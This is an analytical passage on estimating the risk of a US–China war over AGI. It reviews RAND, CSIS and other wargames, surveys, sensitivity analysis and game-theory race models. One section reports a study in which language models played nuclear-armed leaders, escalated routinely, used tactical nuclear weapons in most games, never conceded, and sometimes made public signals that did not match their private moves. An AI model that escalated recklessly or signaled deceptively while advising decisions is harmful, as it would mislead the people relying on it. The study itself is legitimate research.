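Within each capital, the two beliefs probably rise together. If an event convinced Xi that American AGI was close, he would also learn something from it about what AGI could do, so a modeler should not draw his *L* and *p* independently. The American ranges apply only until Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a model that runs to 2030 needs a separate and wider set of values for his successor.

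## What games and experiments show

Speeches and policies can suggest what leaders believe about AGI, but not how they would act on those beliefs. According to the attack condition, leaders become more willing to attack as they grow more certain that a rival will get AGI first, or more afraid of the consequences. No president is known to have faced a decision about whether to attack a rival over AGI, so researchers have put people, and lately AI models, into imaginary crises.

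In most of these studies, all participants face the same crisis, and researchers observe what they believe and recommend. If the people who fear AGI most also recommend force most often, that fear may be the reason, or an existing distrust of China may make them quicker both to believe the worst about Chinese AI and to recommend force. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying belief themselves, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants an alarming intelligence briefing and the rest a reassuring one. With enough participants, distrust of China will be about equally common in both halves, so it can't explain a large difference in their recommendations.

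### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants discuss an AI crisis with a simulated national security adviser and recommend a course of action to the president. RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios when it published its first results, according to Rich Girven, who describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Participants included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says there have been hundreds of simulations.

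*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or act against China's. Those who emphasized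 safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

This is what the attack condition predicts, but RAND observed these beliefs and did not vary them. All the players read the same reports, so those who saw a first-mover advantage may have differed from the others in many ways. Some may also have chosen a tough response first and then found a reason for it. "More aggressive" is a broad description too, since a player could counter China's progress without recommending an attack.

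The scenario comes closer to varying belief about the rival's progress. In the first turn, China seems to be a year from AGI, and in the second, an American company seems to have already achieved it. If RAND had asked each player for a private recommendation after each turn, the change between them might have shown how much the rival's progress mattered. But the second turn also adds the problem of what to do about the company, and all the players took the turns in the same order. The players also argued about whether the technical claims were true, so two players with the same briefing could have had very different values of *p*.

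The sample is fairly small. Girven's total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 people per session, so if these six runs were typical, around 80 people took part. All of them played advisers to an American president, so the runs did not examine Beijing's side of the problem.

More sessions would not necessarily help, because many of the other scenarios are about something else. *Infinite Potential*, a report in the same series by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, covers a robot insurgency. RAND published a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, in March 2026, and a two-player game called Breakwater in April. Each player in a two-player game has a real opponent to misjudge, so such a game could in principle test second-order beliefs, which a single committee can't do. The designer could tell one player that AGI will be decisive and the other that it won't, then see whether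 either works out what the other believes.

An older game, Intelligence Rising, does have opposing teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers have grown more worried about this over time. Their conclusions come from facilitators' observations of players who became desperate, not from an experiment that assigned desperation at random. "Sometimes" is also hard to turn into a probability. The developers drew on 43 games, and a handful of attacks in those games would reflect the rules as well as the players' beliefs.

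### An experiment with security professionals

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the closest thing to a proper test, a wargame held in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, which was defending a small ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same information about the crisis and the military balance. One group also received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and intelligence agencies. The other group knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it.

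The game had three rounds. Purple first threatened the ally, then hit it with limited missile strikes, and finally launched large conventional attacks on both the ally and Green. The players did not know that the organizers had fixed all of Purple's moves in advance.

In most respects the groups did not differ significantly. They used a similar mix of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, chose similar targets, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do recommended a stronger conventional response, arguing that they had to escalate to de-escalate. The first round showed a hint of the same difference. The uninformed group chose 23 medium-strength responses and only four of the mildest kind, while the informed group chose 14 and ten.

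This gives some support to Kreps's view that ambiguity about a rival's AI is dangerous. But CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26 percent chance of at least one being significant at the usual 5 percent level. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups. With two groups in each of two sessions, the 29 sets of answers came from about four conversations, and one persuasive player could have swayed a whole group.

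The null results are no stronger, because each group had only 14 or 15 people. The experiment would probably have detected a rise in support for an option from 20 to 65 percent, but it would usually have missed a rise from 20 to 40 percent. It therefore can't show that beliefs about a rival's AI leave strategy unchanged.

Even a much larger version of the game would not have measured willingness to launch a preventive attack. Purple struck first, so Green was deciding how to respond, not whether to start a war. The AI in the game helped commanders process information, and nobody told the players that Purple was about to gain a decisive advantage, or how soon.

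### The LessWrong pilot

A pilot experiment in 2025 asked people directly whether they would attack. The organizer recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a constant topic. About half, chosen at random, imagined being president of the United States. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly, and that within days or weeks China would give the AI control of the country's systems, including its military. More reliable intelligence would not arrive in time, and the advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities. Of the participants who read this scenario, 38 percent authorized the strike.

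The organizer had only some people read about the crisis, and only they could answer the question about a strike, so there is no comparison group for the 38 percent. The pilot was designed to measure whether the story changed people's forecasts of cooperation. Those who read it gave higher probabilities to all four kinds of US–China cooperation they were asked about. For example, they put the probability of mutual inspections of AI laboratories at 28 percent, compared with 23 percent among those who had not read it. A separate experiment with about 40 Americans used a similar crisis and found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation, though with so few people it could easily have missed one.

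The 38 percent figure is an unreliable estimate of the chance that a president attacks after a Chinese breakthrough, because it represents only eight of about 21 people. Even if the whole group were a random sample of a larger population, the true share in that population could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 59 percent.

A bigger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't fix the more serious problem of who answered. People who join a LessWrong channel have probably spent far more time than most officials thinking about self-improving AI, and they chose to take part. They may find the story more believable than a president would, or they may have thought harder about what a nuclear war would be like. We can't tell whether their answers overstate or understate a leader's willingness to press the button, so we can't correct for the bias. Respondents also risked nothing by pressing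 the button.

The story sets several parameters to extremes at once, with *p* close to 1, *L* enormous and delay impossible. It also adds a unanimous recommendation from people who are supposed to know more than the reader. If a milder story led fewer people to authorize the strike, it would be unclear which difference was responsible. Perhaps the most interesting result is that about six in ten people still refused to authorize the strike.

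### Surveys on preventive strikes

Larger surveys have asked about preventive strikes on nuclear programs. In their 2013 article "Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace," Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told British and American adults about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and randomly varied several facts about it, including whether it was a democracy. Support for a strike was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States when the target was a democracy, mainly because people felt less threatened by democracies and had more moral objections to attacking them. Respondents did not expect attacking a democracy to have much worse consequences or to be much less likely to work.

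The experiment lowered the attack condition's *L* by making the target seem less likely to misuse its new power, and support for attacking fell. This is good evidence that ordinary people respond to stakes roughly as the condition assumes. The condition doesn't include the moral objections unless the modeler counts them as part of *C*. Everyone read that the bomb was six months away, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of beliefs about progress.

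Another survey experiment, also with American respondents, varied the features of the strike instead of the target. Expected civilian casualties had the largest effect on support, and the chance of success mattered too. Respondents preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes when the casualties and effectiveness were the same. If leaders share this preference, the *C* they attach to sabotage will be lower than its physical consequences alone would suggest.

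Research on feelings of national strength is harder to reconcile with the idea that states attack out of fear. Surveys in the United States, China and Russia, and an experiment on Americans, suggest that people become more hawkish when they feel their country is the stronger one. A state falling behind in AI might then be less warlike than its values of *p* and *L* imply. The finding fits better with Burdette and Demelash's judgment that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

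Most surveys about AI and war address other questions, and no large survey appears to have varied what people believe about a rival's AGI and then measured their willingness to attack. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive of these uses, but so, unexpectedly, were people who saw it as risky. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that fear of AI does not simply lead to opposition to military AI. However, people can want their own army to have AI without wanting to attack another country, so support for military AI is weak evidence of willingness to attack.

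The public does not decide whether to carry out covert sabotage or a surprise strike. Public opinion matters mainly through *C*, because a president who expects an attack to infuriate voters has one more reason to hold back. Public anger is a weaker consideration for leaders in Beijing.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can use AI models as players much more easily than they can recruit officials. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The scale of actions ran from complete surrender (−95) through the first use of tactical nuclear weapons (450) to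 all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

The models' predictions were often reasonable, but their underestimates of opponents were large, averaging 135 points for GPT-5.2 and 179 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed and Gemini more aggression, while Claude's errors in the two directions nearly canceled out.

The worst mistakes resembled missed warnings. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated suddenly against opponents that had come to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but it forecast another threat. The simulation also sometimes made a model's move more aggressive than the model had chosen, and told only that model. The opponent could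 see the move but not the intention behind it, much like the Chinese team that watched the American carrier in Swaine's simulation.

Two of Payne's results bear on preventive attack. In every game with a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted. But the instructions told them that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that line in its reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The result on deadlines is more suggestive. The median of GPT-5.2's highest escalation in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. If people reacted at all similarly, a briefing that gave a date for a rival's AGI might be more dangerous than one that gave the same odds without a date. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he did not vary time pressure by itself. None of the scenarios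 involved a breakthrough in AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that these simulated leaders can stand in for human ones. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but no human leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, whereas Khrushchev made one in 1962 when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that held leaders back in that crisis, although he adds that eighty years without nuclear use may partly be luck.

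The rules may explain some of this. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and enough territory wins, so a model that never concedes might just be playing to win. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. But if one sentence in the instructions can matter this much, the results can't be treated as a measurement of how leaders behave.

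Direct comparisons with people are also discouraging. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive, were highly sensitive to the scenario's wording, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last failing is especially relevant here because the difficulty lies in modeling leaders who may hold different beliefs.

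Language models could still help to prepare an experiment on people. A researcher could run a briefing through a model thousands of times, find any sentence that greatly changes the responses, and rewrite it before officials read it. The models' tendencies would also matter directly if leaders came to rely on them for advice, which League and Dawson think is increasingly likely. A president's estimate of *p* might then come partly from a model whose answers tend toward the worst case.

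### An experiment that would vary both beliefs

None of these studies varies a leader's stakes belief and progress belief separately. A study that did so would not be very hard to run. Researchers could ask former officials and military officers to advise the president of an imaginary nuclear-armed state whose rival is trying to build AGI. Imaginary countries are less realistic than real ones, but participants already have opinions about China that a two-page briefing would not change.

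Each participant would receive one of four briefings at random. Two would predict that AGI will give its owner a modest lead that others can match within a year, and two would predict lasting dominance, including the ability to disarm nuclear rivals. Within each pair, intelligence agencies would put the chance that the rival gets AGI first at 20 percent in one briefing and 80 percent in the other. All four would give the same date for that forecast, the same chance that a strike would work and the same likely retaliation. Participants would then choose between doing nothing, negotiating, covert sabotage and a missile strike.

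The table shows the expected benefit of a missile strike if participants believed the briefings, with *L* = 20 for a modest lead, *L* = 90 for dominance, and *q* = 0.5.

| | Rival has a 20 percent chance | Rival has an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modest, short lead | 2 | 8 |
| Lasting dominance | 9 | 36 |

If a strike costs 20, only the people in the bottom right cell should favor one. Since participants would judge the costs differently, support might more realistically be 5 percent in the top left cell, 10 percent in the top right and bottom left, and 35 percent in the bottom right. Detecting that pattern reliably would take about 90 people in each cell, or 360 in total, which is more than twelve times as many as CSIS had. The participants would therefore have to answer individually online instead of meeting for a game, which would also keep them from influencing one another.

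The researchers should also ask participants for their own estimates of *p*, *L*, *q* and *C*. Someone who reads that AGI brings dominance may conclude that the rival must be working harder on it, so a briefing meant to change *L* could change *p* too. Half of the participants should give their estimates before choosing and half afterward, in case giving them first makes people more calculating. The researchers could then test directly whether people attack when their own estimates satisfy the condition.

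Each possible result would lead to a different model:

- If support jumps only when both beliefs are high, the condition is right to multiply *p* by *L*. A modeler then needs to know how often the same leader holds both beliefs, and not just how common each one is.
- If stakes matter but progress doesn't, people who fear AGI would attack early, without waiting for evidence that the rival is close. Better intelligence about laboratories would do little to prevent war.
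- If progress matters but stakes don't, people are reacting to the approach of a deadline without asking what happens when it passes. The model would need a separate term for time pressure.
- If support falls when the rival is close, participants may think it is too late to stop the program. Their estimates of *q* would show whether this is the reason.
- If beliefs change support for sabotage but not for missiles, the model should estimate the two risks separately.

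The experiment would be much better at measuring how participants' choices change with their beliefs than how often leaders attack. If 35 percent of retired officials recommend a strike in a questionnaire, that doesn't mean a president would order one 35 percent of the time. Recruiting Chinese participants would be especially valuable because there is so little evidence about Beijing, but they might not feel free to answer honestly.

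Support might also be about the same in all four cells. If the participants' own estimates of *p* and *L* did not change either, the briefings failed to persuade them and the researchers should write better ones. But if the estimates changed and the recommendations did not, most participants would be refusing to attack a nuclear power whatever they thought about AGI. Modelers would then do better to study what leaders believe about retaliation.

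## How far the estimate moves when beliefs change

The evidence about leaders' beliefs supports only wide ranges, and no experiment has shown how those beliefs would change a decision to attack. How much these gaps matter depends on how sensitive the estimate of war risk is to the beliefs. A modeler can test this with sensitivity analysis, which involves changing a model's inputs and recording how much its output changes.

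In an example with invented numbers, a modeler's best guess is that a leader in Beijing has *p* = 0.4 and *L* = 25, and thinks a strike would have *q* = 0.5 and *C* = 20. The expected benefit of striking is 0.5 × 0.4 × 25 = 5, so the ratio of benefit to cost, *qpL*/*C*, is 0.25. The leader attacks only if this ratio is above 1.

### One input at a time, then all together

The simplest analysis changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their best-guess values. In the table, *p* and *L* vary over the earlier ranges for Beijing, and the ranges for *q* and *C* are invented.

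| Input | Range | Ratio of benefit to cost |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.15–0.7 | 0.09–0.44 |
| *L* | 10–70 | 0.10–0.70 |
| *q* | 0.25–0.75 | 0.13–0.38 |
| *C* | 10–40 | 0.13–0.50 |

If *p* is 0.7 and *L* is 70, both within their ranges, the ratio is 1.2 and the leader attacks. No single change brings the ratio up to 1, so a modeler who changed only one value at a time would wrongly report that this leader never attacks.

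*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on simulation, says that changing one input at a time can reveal thresholds in each input's effect. But this method can't reveal a threshold that the leader crosses only when two inputs change together. Most studies still use it or examine small changes around a single best guess, according to *sensobol* (2021), a paper on software for broader analyses.

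A global analysis changes all the inputs together. The modeler gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from each distribution, checks whether the leader attacks in the model, and repeats this thousands of times. This finds the combinations of inputs that lead to an attack, but the modeler has to choose the distributions, and the evidence about leaders is barely enough to set a range for each input, let alone a distribution.

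### Close to the threshold

The modeler can start with a single distribution for the ratio itself, specifically the highest ratio this leader reaches before the end of 2030. The logarithm of this ratio has a normal distribution. The best guess for the ratio is still 0.25, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so there is about a two in three chance that the true ratio is between 0.125 and 0.5. The attack threshold of 1 is two doublings, or two standard deviations, above 0.25, so the ratio has a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding it.

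| | Median ratio | Standard deviation | Chance that the ratio is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | factor of 2 | 2.3 percent |
| Half a deviation closer | 0.35 | factor of 2 | 6.7 percent |
| A full deviation closer | 0.50 | factor of 2 | 15.9 percent |
| Same median, double the spread | 0.25 | factor of 4 | 15.9 percent |

One change of opinion could produce the third row. If the best guess for *L* is 50 instead of 25, the median ratio doubles and the chance of crossing the threshold rises sevenfold. The chance rises so steeply because it depends only on the part of the bell curve beyond the threshold. Most of the curve lies well below the threshold, where a modest change in belief doesn't affect the decision, but shifting the whole curve toward the threshold moves a much thicker part of it across.

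In the last row, the estimated risk rises even though nothing about the leader has changed and the modeler has only become less sure of the ratio. If the best guess is that the leader stays at peace, a true ratio below the estimate makes no difference, but one far enough above it means an attack. More doubt makes that error more likely, so it raises the estimated risk. If the best guess were that the leader attacks, more doubt would lower it.

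The wider spread is closer to what the evidence supports. The earlier range for Beijing's *L* was 10 to 70, with about a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. That implies a standard deviation of about a factor of four, even if the modeler knows *p*, *q* and *C* exactly. But a normal curve has no upper limit, while *p* can't exceed 1 and *L* can't exceed 100. A modeler who uses the wider spread should discard the impossible values, which would lower the figure somewhat.

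The estimate is less sensitive if leaders don't follow a sharp threshold. Suppose the ratio at which this leader would attack is also uncertain by a factor of two, because of mood, advice and luck. The starting risk is then 7.9 percent, and moving the median one standard deviation closer to the threshold raises it to 24 percent, a threefold increase instead of a sevenfold one.

A leader who crosses the threshold thinks attacking would be better than not attacking, but war may not follow. The leader might still wait for better intelligence or try to negotiate, the target of sabotage might never find out who did it, and a government that knew who had attacked it might decide not to fight. If half of the leaders who cross the threshold order a strike, and half of those strikes lead to war, the risk of war is 0.6 percent in the first row and 4 percent in the last two. These later steps reduce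 the risk in every row by the same proportion, so it still differs sevenfold between the first row and the last two.

### Which input matters most

A modeler who can investigate only one belief will want to know which one contributes most to the uncertainty in the estimate. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain a popular method, Sobol' indices, which divides the variance of a model's output (a measure of how widely it spreads around its mean) into shares. An input's main effect is the share it explains by itself, and an interaction is a further share that appears only when two or more inputs vary together. In their example, a ten-parameter model of the strength of materials, one parameter explained about 70 percent of the variance by itself, and its interaction with another explained 6 percent.

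In the war example, suppose that *L* accounts for 50 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio *qpL*/*C*, *p* for 25 percent, *C* for 15 percent and *q* for 10 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent because taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum. The shares are very different if the output is the decision whether to attack.

| Source of variance | Share for the logarithm of the ratio | Share for the decision |
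|---|---|---|
| *L* alone | 50 percent | 16 percent |
| *p* alone | 25 percent | 5 percent |
| *C* alone | 15 percent | 3 percent |
| *q* alone | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| Interactions | 0 | 75 percent |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Three-quarters of the variance in the decision comes from interactions, because this leader usually attacks only when several inputs are unfavorable at once. Learning Xi's exact *L* would remove half of the modeler's uncertainty about the ratio, as measured by variance, but on average only a sixth of the uncertainty about whether he attacks.

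Sobol' indices assume that the inputs are independent, which *p* and *L* probably are not. For dependent inputs, Francom and Nachtsheim describe Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide the gains from cooperation among players. An input's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much it adds to each possible combination of the other inputs.

Dependence between the two beliefs also changes the risk itself. If the logarithms of *p* and *L* have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 2.3 to 4.3 percent. A modeler who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by almost half.

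### Two capitals

Washington has its own ratio for an attack on China's AI program. Suppose Washington's chance of crossing the threshold is also 2.3 percent. The chance that at least one of the two governments crosses depends on how closely their beliefs are correlated.

- If they are independent, the chance is 4.5 percent.
- If the logarithms of the two ratios have a correlation of 0.5, it is 4.1 percent.
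- If they are perfectly correlated, it is 2.3 percent, because both capitals cross or neither does.

A striking demonstration of AI's military power might alarm both governments and so raise the correlation. News that one country had pulled far ahead might alarm only the other's government, which would lower the correlation.

Correlation matters less than the beliefs themselves. Going from perfect correlation to independence only about doubles the chance that at least one government crosses the threshold, from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. With independence, moving both medians one standard deviation closer to the threshold raises that chance from 4.5 to 29 percent. But under perfect correlation, if one government wants to attack, so does the other, and each may strike early for fear of being struck first. This would be preemptive rather than preventive war, which the 2.3 percent figure leaves out,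 so the modeler would need to add it separately.

### Changing the technology but not the beliefs

Now suppose the technology changes but the Chinese leader's beliefs don't. In one case, an American company has a 10 percent chance of giving the United States dominance if China leaves it alone. In the other, the chance is 60 percent. For simplicity, assume the leader attacks whenever the ratio is above 1 and a strike really has a 50 percent chance of working.

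| | True chance of dominance is 10 percent | True chance of dominance is 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China attacks | 2.3 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Share of attacks that are unnecessary | 90 percent | 40 percent |
| Chance that the United States gains dominance | 9.9 percent | 59.3 percent |

A sixfold change in the technology greatly affects who ends up dominant and whether an attack was unnecessary, meaning that the United States would not have gained dominance if there had been no attack. It does not change the chance of an attack. A change in belief of only half a standard deviation would nearly triple that chance, even if the technology stayed the same.

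The leader's beliefs would eventually change. A modeler could assume that real progress on this scale moves the leader's median ratio half a standard deviation closer to the threshold within two years, which would raise the chance of an attack to 6.7 percent. If the modeler states that link as a separate assumption, critics can dispute how quickly leaders learn without disputing the forecast of AI progress.

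### RAND's model of the race

Most game-theory models of the AGI race predict something other than war. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that must each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and a faster one with less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one of them will develop AGI.

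The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* once AGI arrives, whoever develops it. This cost covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and instability between great powers, and is separate from the *C* in the attack condition.

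The table gives one country's expected payoffs, calculated from RAND's formulas with the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10.

| | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Choose baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* = 60 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* = 34 |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* = 66 | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* = 50 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although both would have had 60 at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

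(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the rival doesn't. Here it is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which exceeds the cost of 10. If *c* rises to 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 56, so both can safely stay at the baseline pace if each trusts the other to do the same. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation needs ways to verify what the rival is doing.

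In a second version, AGI might arrive in any of many rounds, and countries earn smaller returns from AI until it does. Each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. With the numbers above, the net gain from accelerating is 16 − 10 = 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, neither country will accelerate alone as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating does before AGI arrives (6 × 0.1/0.9). If the chance is 50 percent, the baseline pace must earn at least 6 more per round. So a belief that AGI is near makes restraint harder to sustain, even if nobody's opinion of its value has changed.

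The report requires only that *A*, *B* and *c* are positive, *x* is between zero and one half, and the chance of AGI in each round is between zero and one. It gives no numerical estimates. It also assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks identically, and leaves differing perceptions to future work.

A small extension suggests why they matter. Suppose Washington uses the numbers above, while Beijing thinks that being first is worth only 30 more than being second. Beijing's gain from accelerating alone would be 0.2 × 30 = 6, less than the cost of 10, so it would prefer that both countries keep to the baseline pace. But if it knows that Washington will accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it will incur *c* anyway and accelerating improves its odds of being first. Washington's beliefs then lead both countries to accelerate. If Beijing wrongly expects Washington to hold back,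 it stays at the baseline pace and probably loses the race.

The same point explains why RAND's model seems to conflict with Tan's. In Tan's model, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when states deploy AGI, while in RAND's, *c* can keep both countries at the baseline pace. Tan says the results differ because RAND models the choice before a race begins, while his model starts with the race under way. In RAND's model too, *c* drops out of the comparison once a country is sure that its rival will accelerate.

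RAND's model predicts whether countries will race, but it doesn't predict whether they will fight. It includes war only as part of *c*, the cost that might lead them to slow down. To get a war-risk estimate from the model, a modeler would have to add the probability that a race leads to an attack, which is what the estimate is meant to find.

### Sabotage, restraint and war

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, comes closer to addressing preventive attack. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. It then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes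 the situation less stable. In the last version, growing risks of misuse, loss of control or proliferation can create conditions for cooperation.

Root's first result bears on the risk of sabotage, and states could sabotage each other's laboratories for years without going to war. The result describes an equilibrium, a combination of strategies that neither side wants to abandon alone, so it doesn't predict how often sabotage would happen. The version with preemptive strikes is closer to war, but a modeler would still need to know how likely leaders are to hold beliefs that match its payoffs.

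Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude the opposite, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model, restraint can be stable only if *c* outweighs the gain from accelerating, and even then a race remains possible. Game theory can't settle which conclusion applies without evidence about what the two governments think they would gain and lose.

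No published probability of a US–China war over AGI appears to vary what leaders believe. The closest is Delaney's estimate, but it gives the chance that China slows the American program and the United States backs down (about 25 percent), not the chance of war. Delaney multiplies probabilities together, so halving his 70 percent chance that China expects disempowerment only halves the result, to about 13 percent. In a model with a threshold, a change in the strength of China's fear would move the estimate much more sharply.

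Other authors discuss how likely war is without giving a number. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes only that war caused by AI is more likely than its author had thought. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give a formula for the risk of war between great powers. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm things down fail. They also identify great powers' perceptions of threat as one of five factors that recur across the dangers they study. But they judge only the direction in which AI pushes each part of the formula, so a "likely" increase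 is one that will probably happen, whatever its size. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war.

### Can belief parameters justify any number?

A serious objection to modeling belief is that nobody can observe what Xi thinks AGI is worth, so a modeler can get a frightening estimate by assuming that he fears it or a reassuring one by assuming that he doesn't. In the example, where the standard deviation is a factor of two, the modeler can get almost any result by choosing the median ratio.

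| Desired chance of crossing the threshold | Median ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.20 |
| 5 percent | 0.32 |
| 10 percent | 0.41 |
| 25 percent | 0.63 |
| 50 percent | 1.00 |

With *q* at 0.5 and *C* at 20, Beijing's ranges for *p* and *L* allow ratios from about 0.04 to 1.2, so every row of the table is compatible with the evidence.

A war-risk model that leaves out leaders' beliefs about AGI still depends on assumptions about them. A modeler who assumes that leaders know the truth about AGI, or that they all expect the winner to take everything, has also chosen values for their beliefs, but in a way that is harder for readers to see and dispute. Capability-driven models therefore share this weakness, but pointing that out doesn't give an official a more reliable estimate.

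A better reply is to publish ranges instead of a single figure, and to give the reasons for each range before running the model. In the example, the modeler would report a chance of crossing the threshold between 1 and 50 percent, depending on which median ratio is right. That range may be too wide to be useful. *sensobol* says modelers avoid global analysis partly because its "destructive honesty" can reveal so much uncertainty that a model becomes largely impractical for making policy. The range would still show anyone who had been treating 2 percent as a fact how uncertain that figure is.

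Ranges also leave the modeler free to choose the shape of the distribution. Suppose the modeler replaces the bell curve in the example with a flat distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. The flat distribution ends 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, below the threshold of two, so the risk falls from 2.3 percent to zero. The shape can also affect which input seems most important. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) cites earlier work in which changing the assumed distributions changed the ranking of the inputs. A modeler should therefore try several plausible shapes and report any that change the conclusion.

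The modeler can also report where the conclusion changes. With *q* = 0.5 and *C* = 20, the leader attacks when *p* × *L* is above 40. Readers can use that threshold whatever they think of Xi. For example, if they are sure that *p* is below 0.5, then *L* would have to be above 80 for him to attack.

Flip points are especially useful when a decision depends on the estimate. Suppose Washington would pay to protect its data centers if the chance of crossing the threshold were above 5 percent. At the model's estimate of 2.3 percent, it would not pay. But it would if the best guess for *L* were 32 instead of 25, and no available evidence can distinguish between those two values. The model therefore can't settle the question, and the decision should depend more on how much protection costs.

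We can hold forecasters to account if they also predict observable signs of belief. For example, suppose one modeler puts Xi's *L* at 70 and gives a 60 percent chance that China will announce a national AGI program by the end of 2027, while another puts his *L* at 15 and gives a 10 percent chance. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

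| | Forecast of 60 percent | Forecast of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| China announces a program | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| China does not | 0.36 | 0.01 |

A single forecasting question would provide little evidence, since China might run a program in secret or announce one for prestige. Forecasters could instead answer dozens, such as whether Beijing will start moving data centers underground, whether it will keep limiting purchases of foreign chips, or whether the White House will order a study of strikes on Chinese AI. A modeler who kept expecting signs of alarm that never came would have to lower *L* or explain why their absence was misleading.

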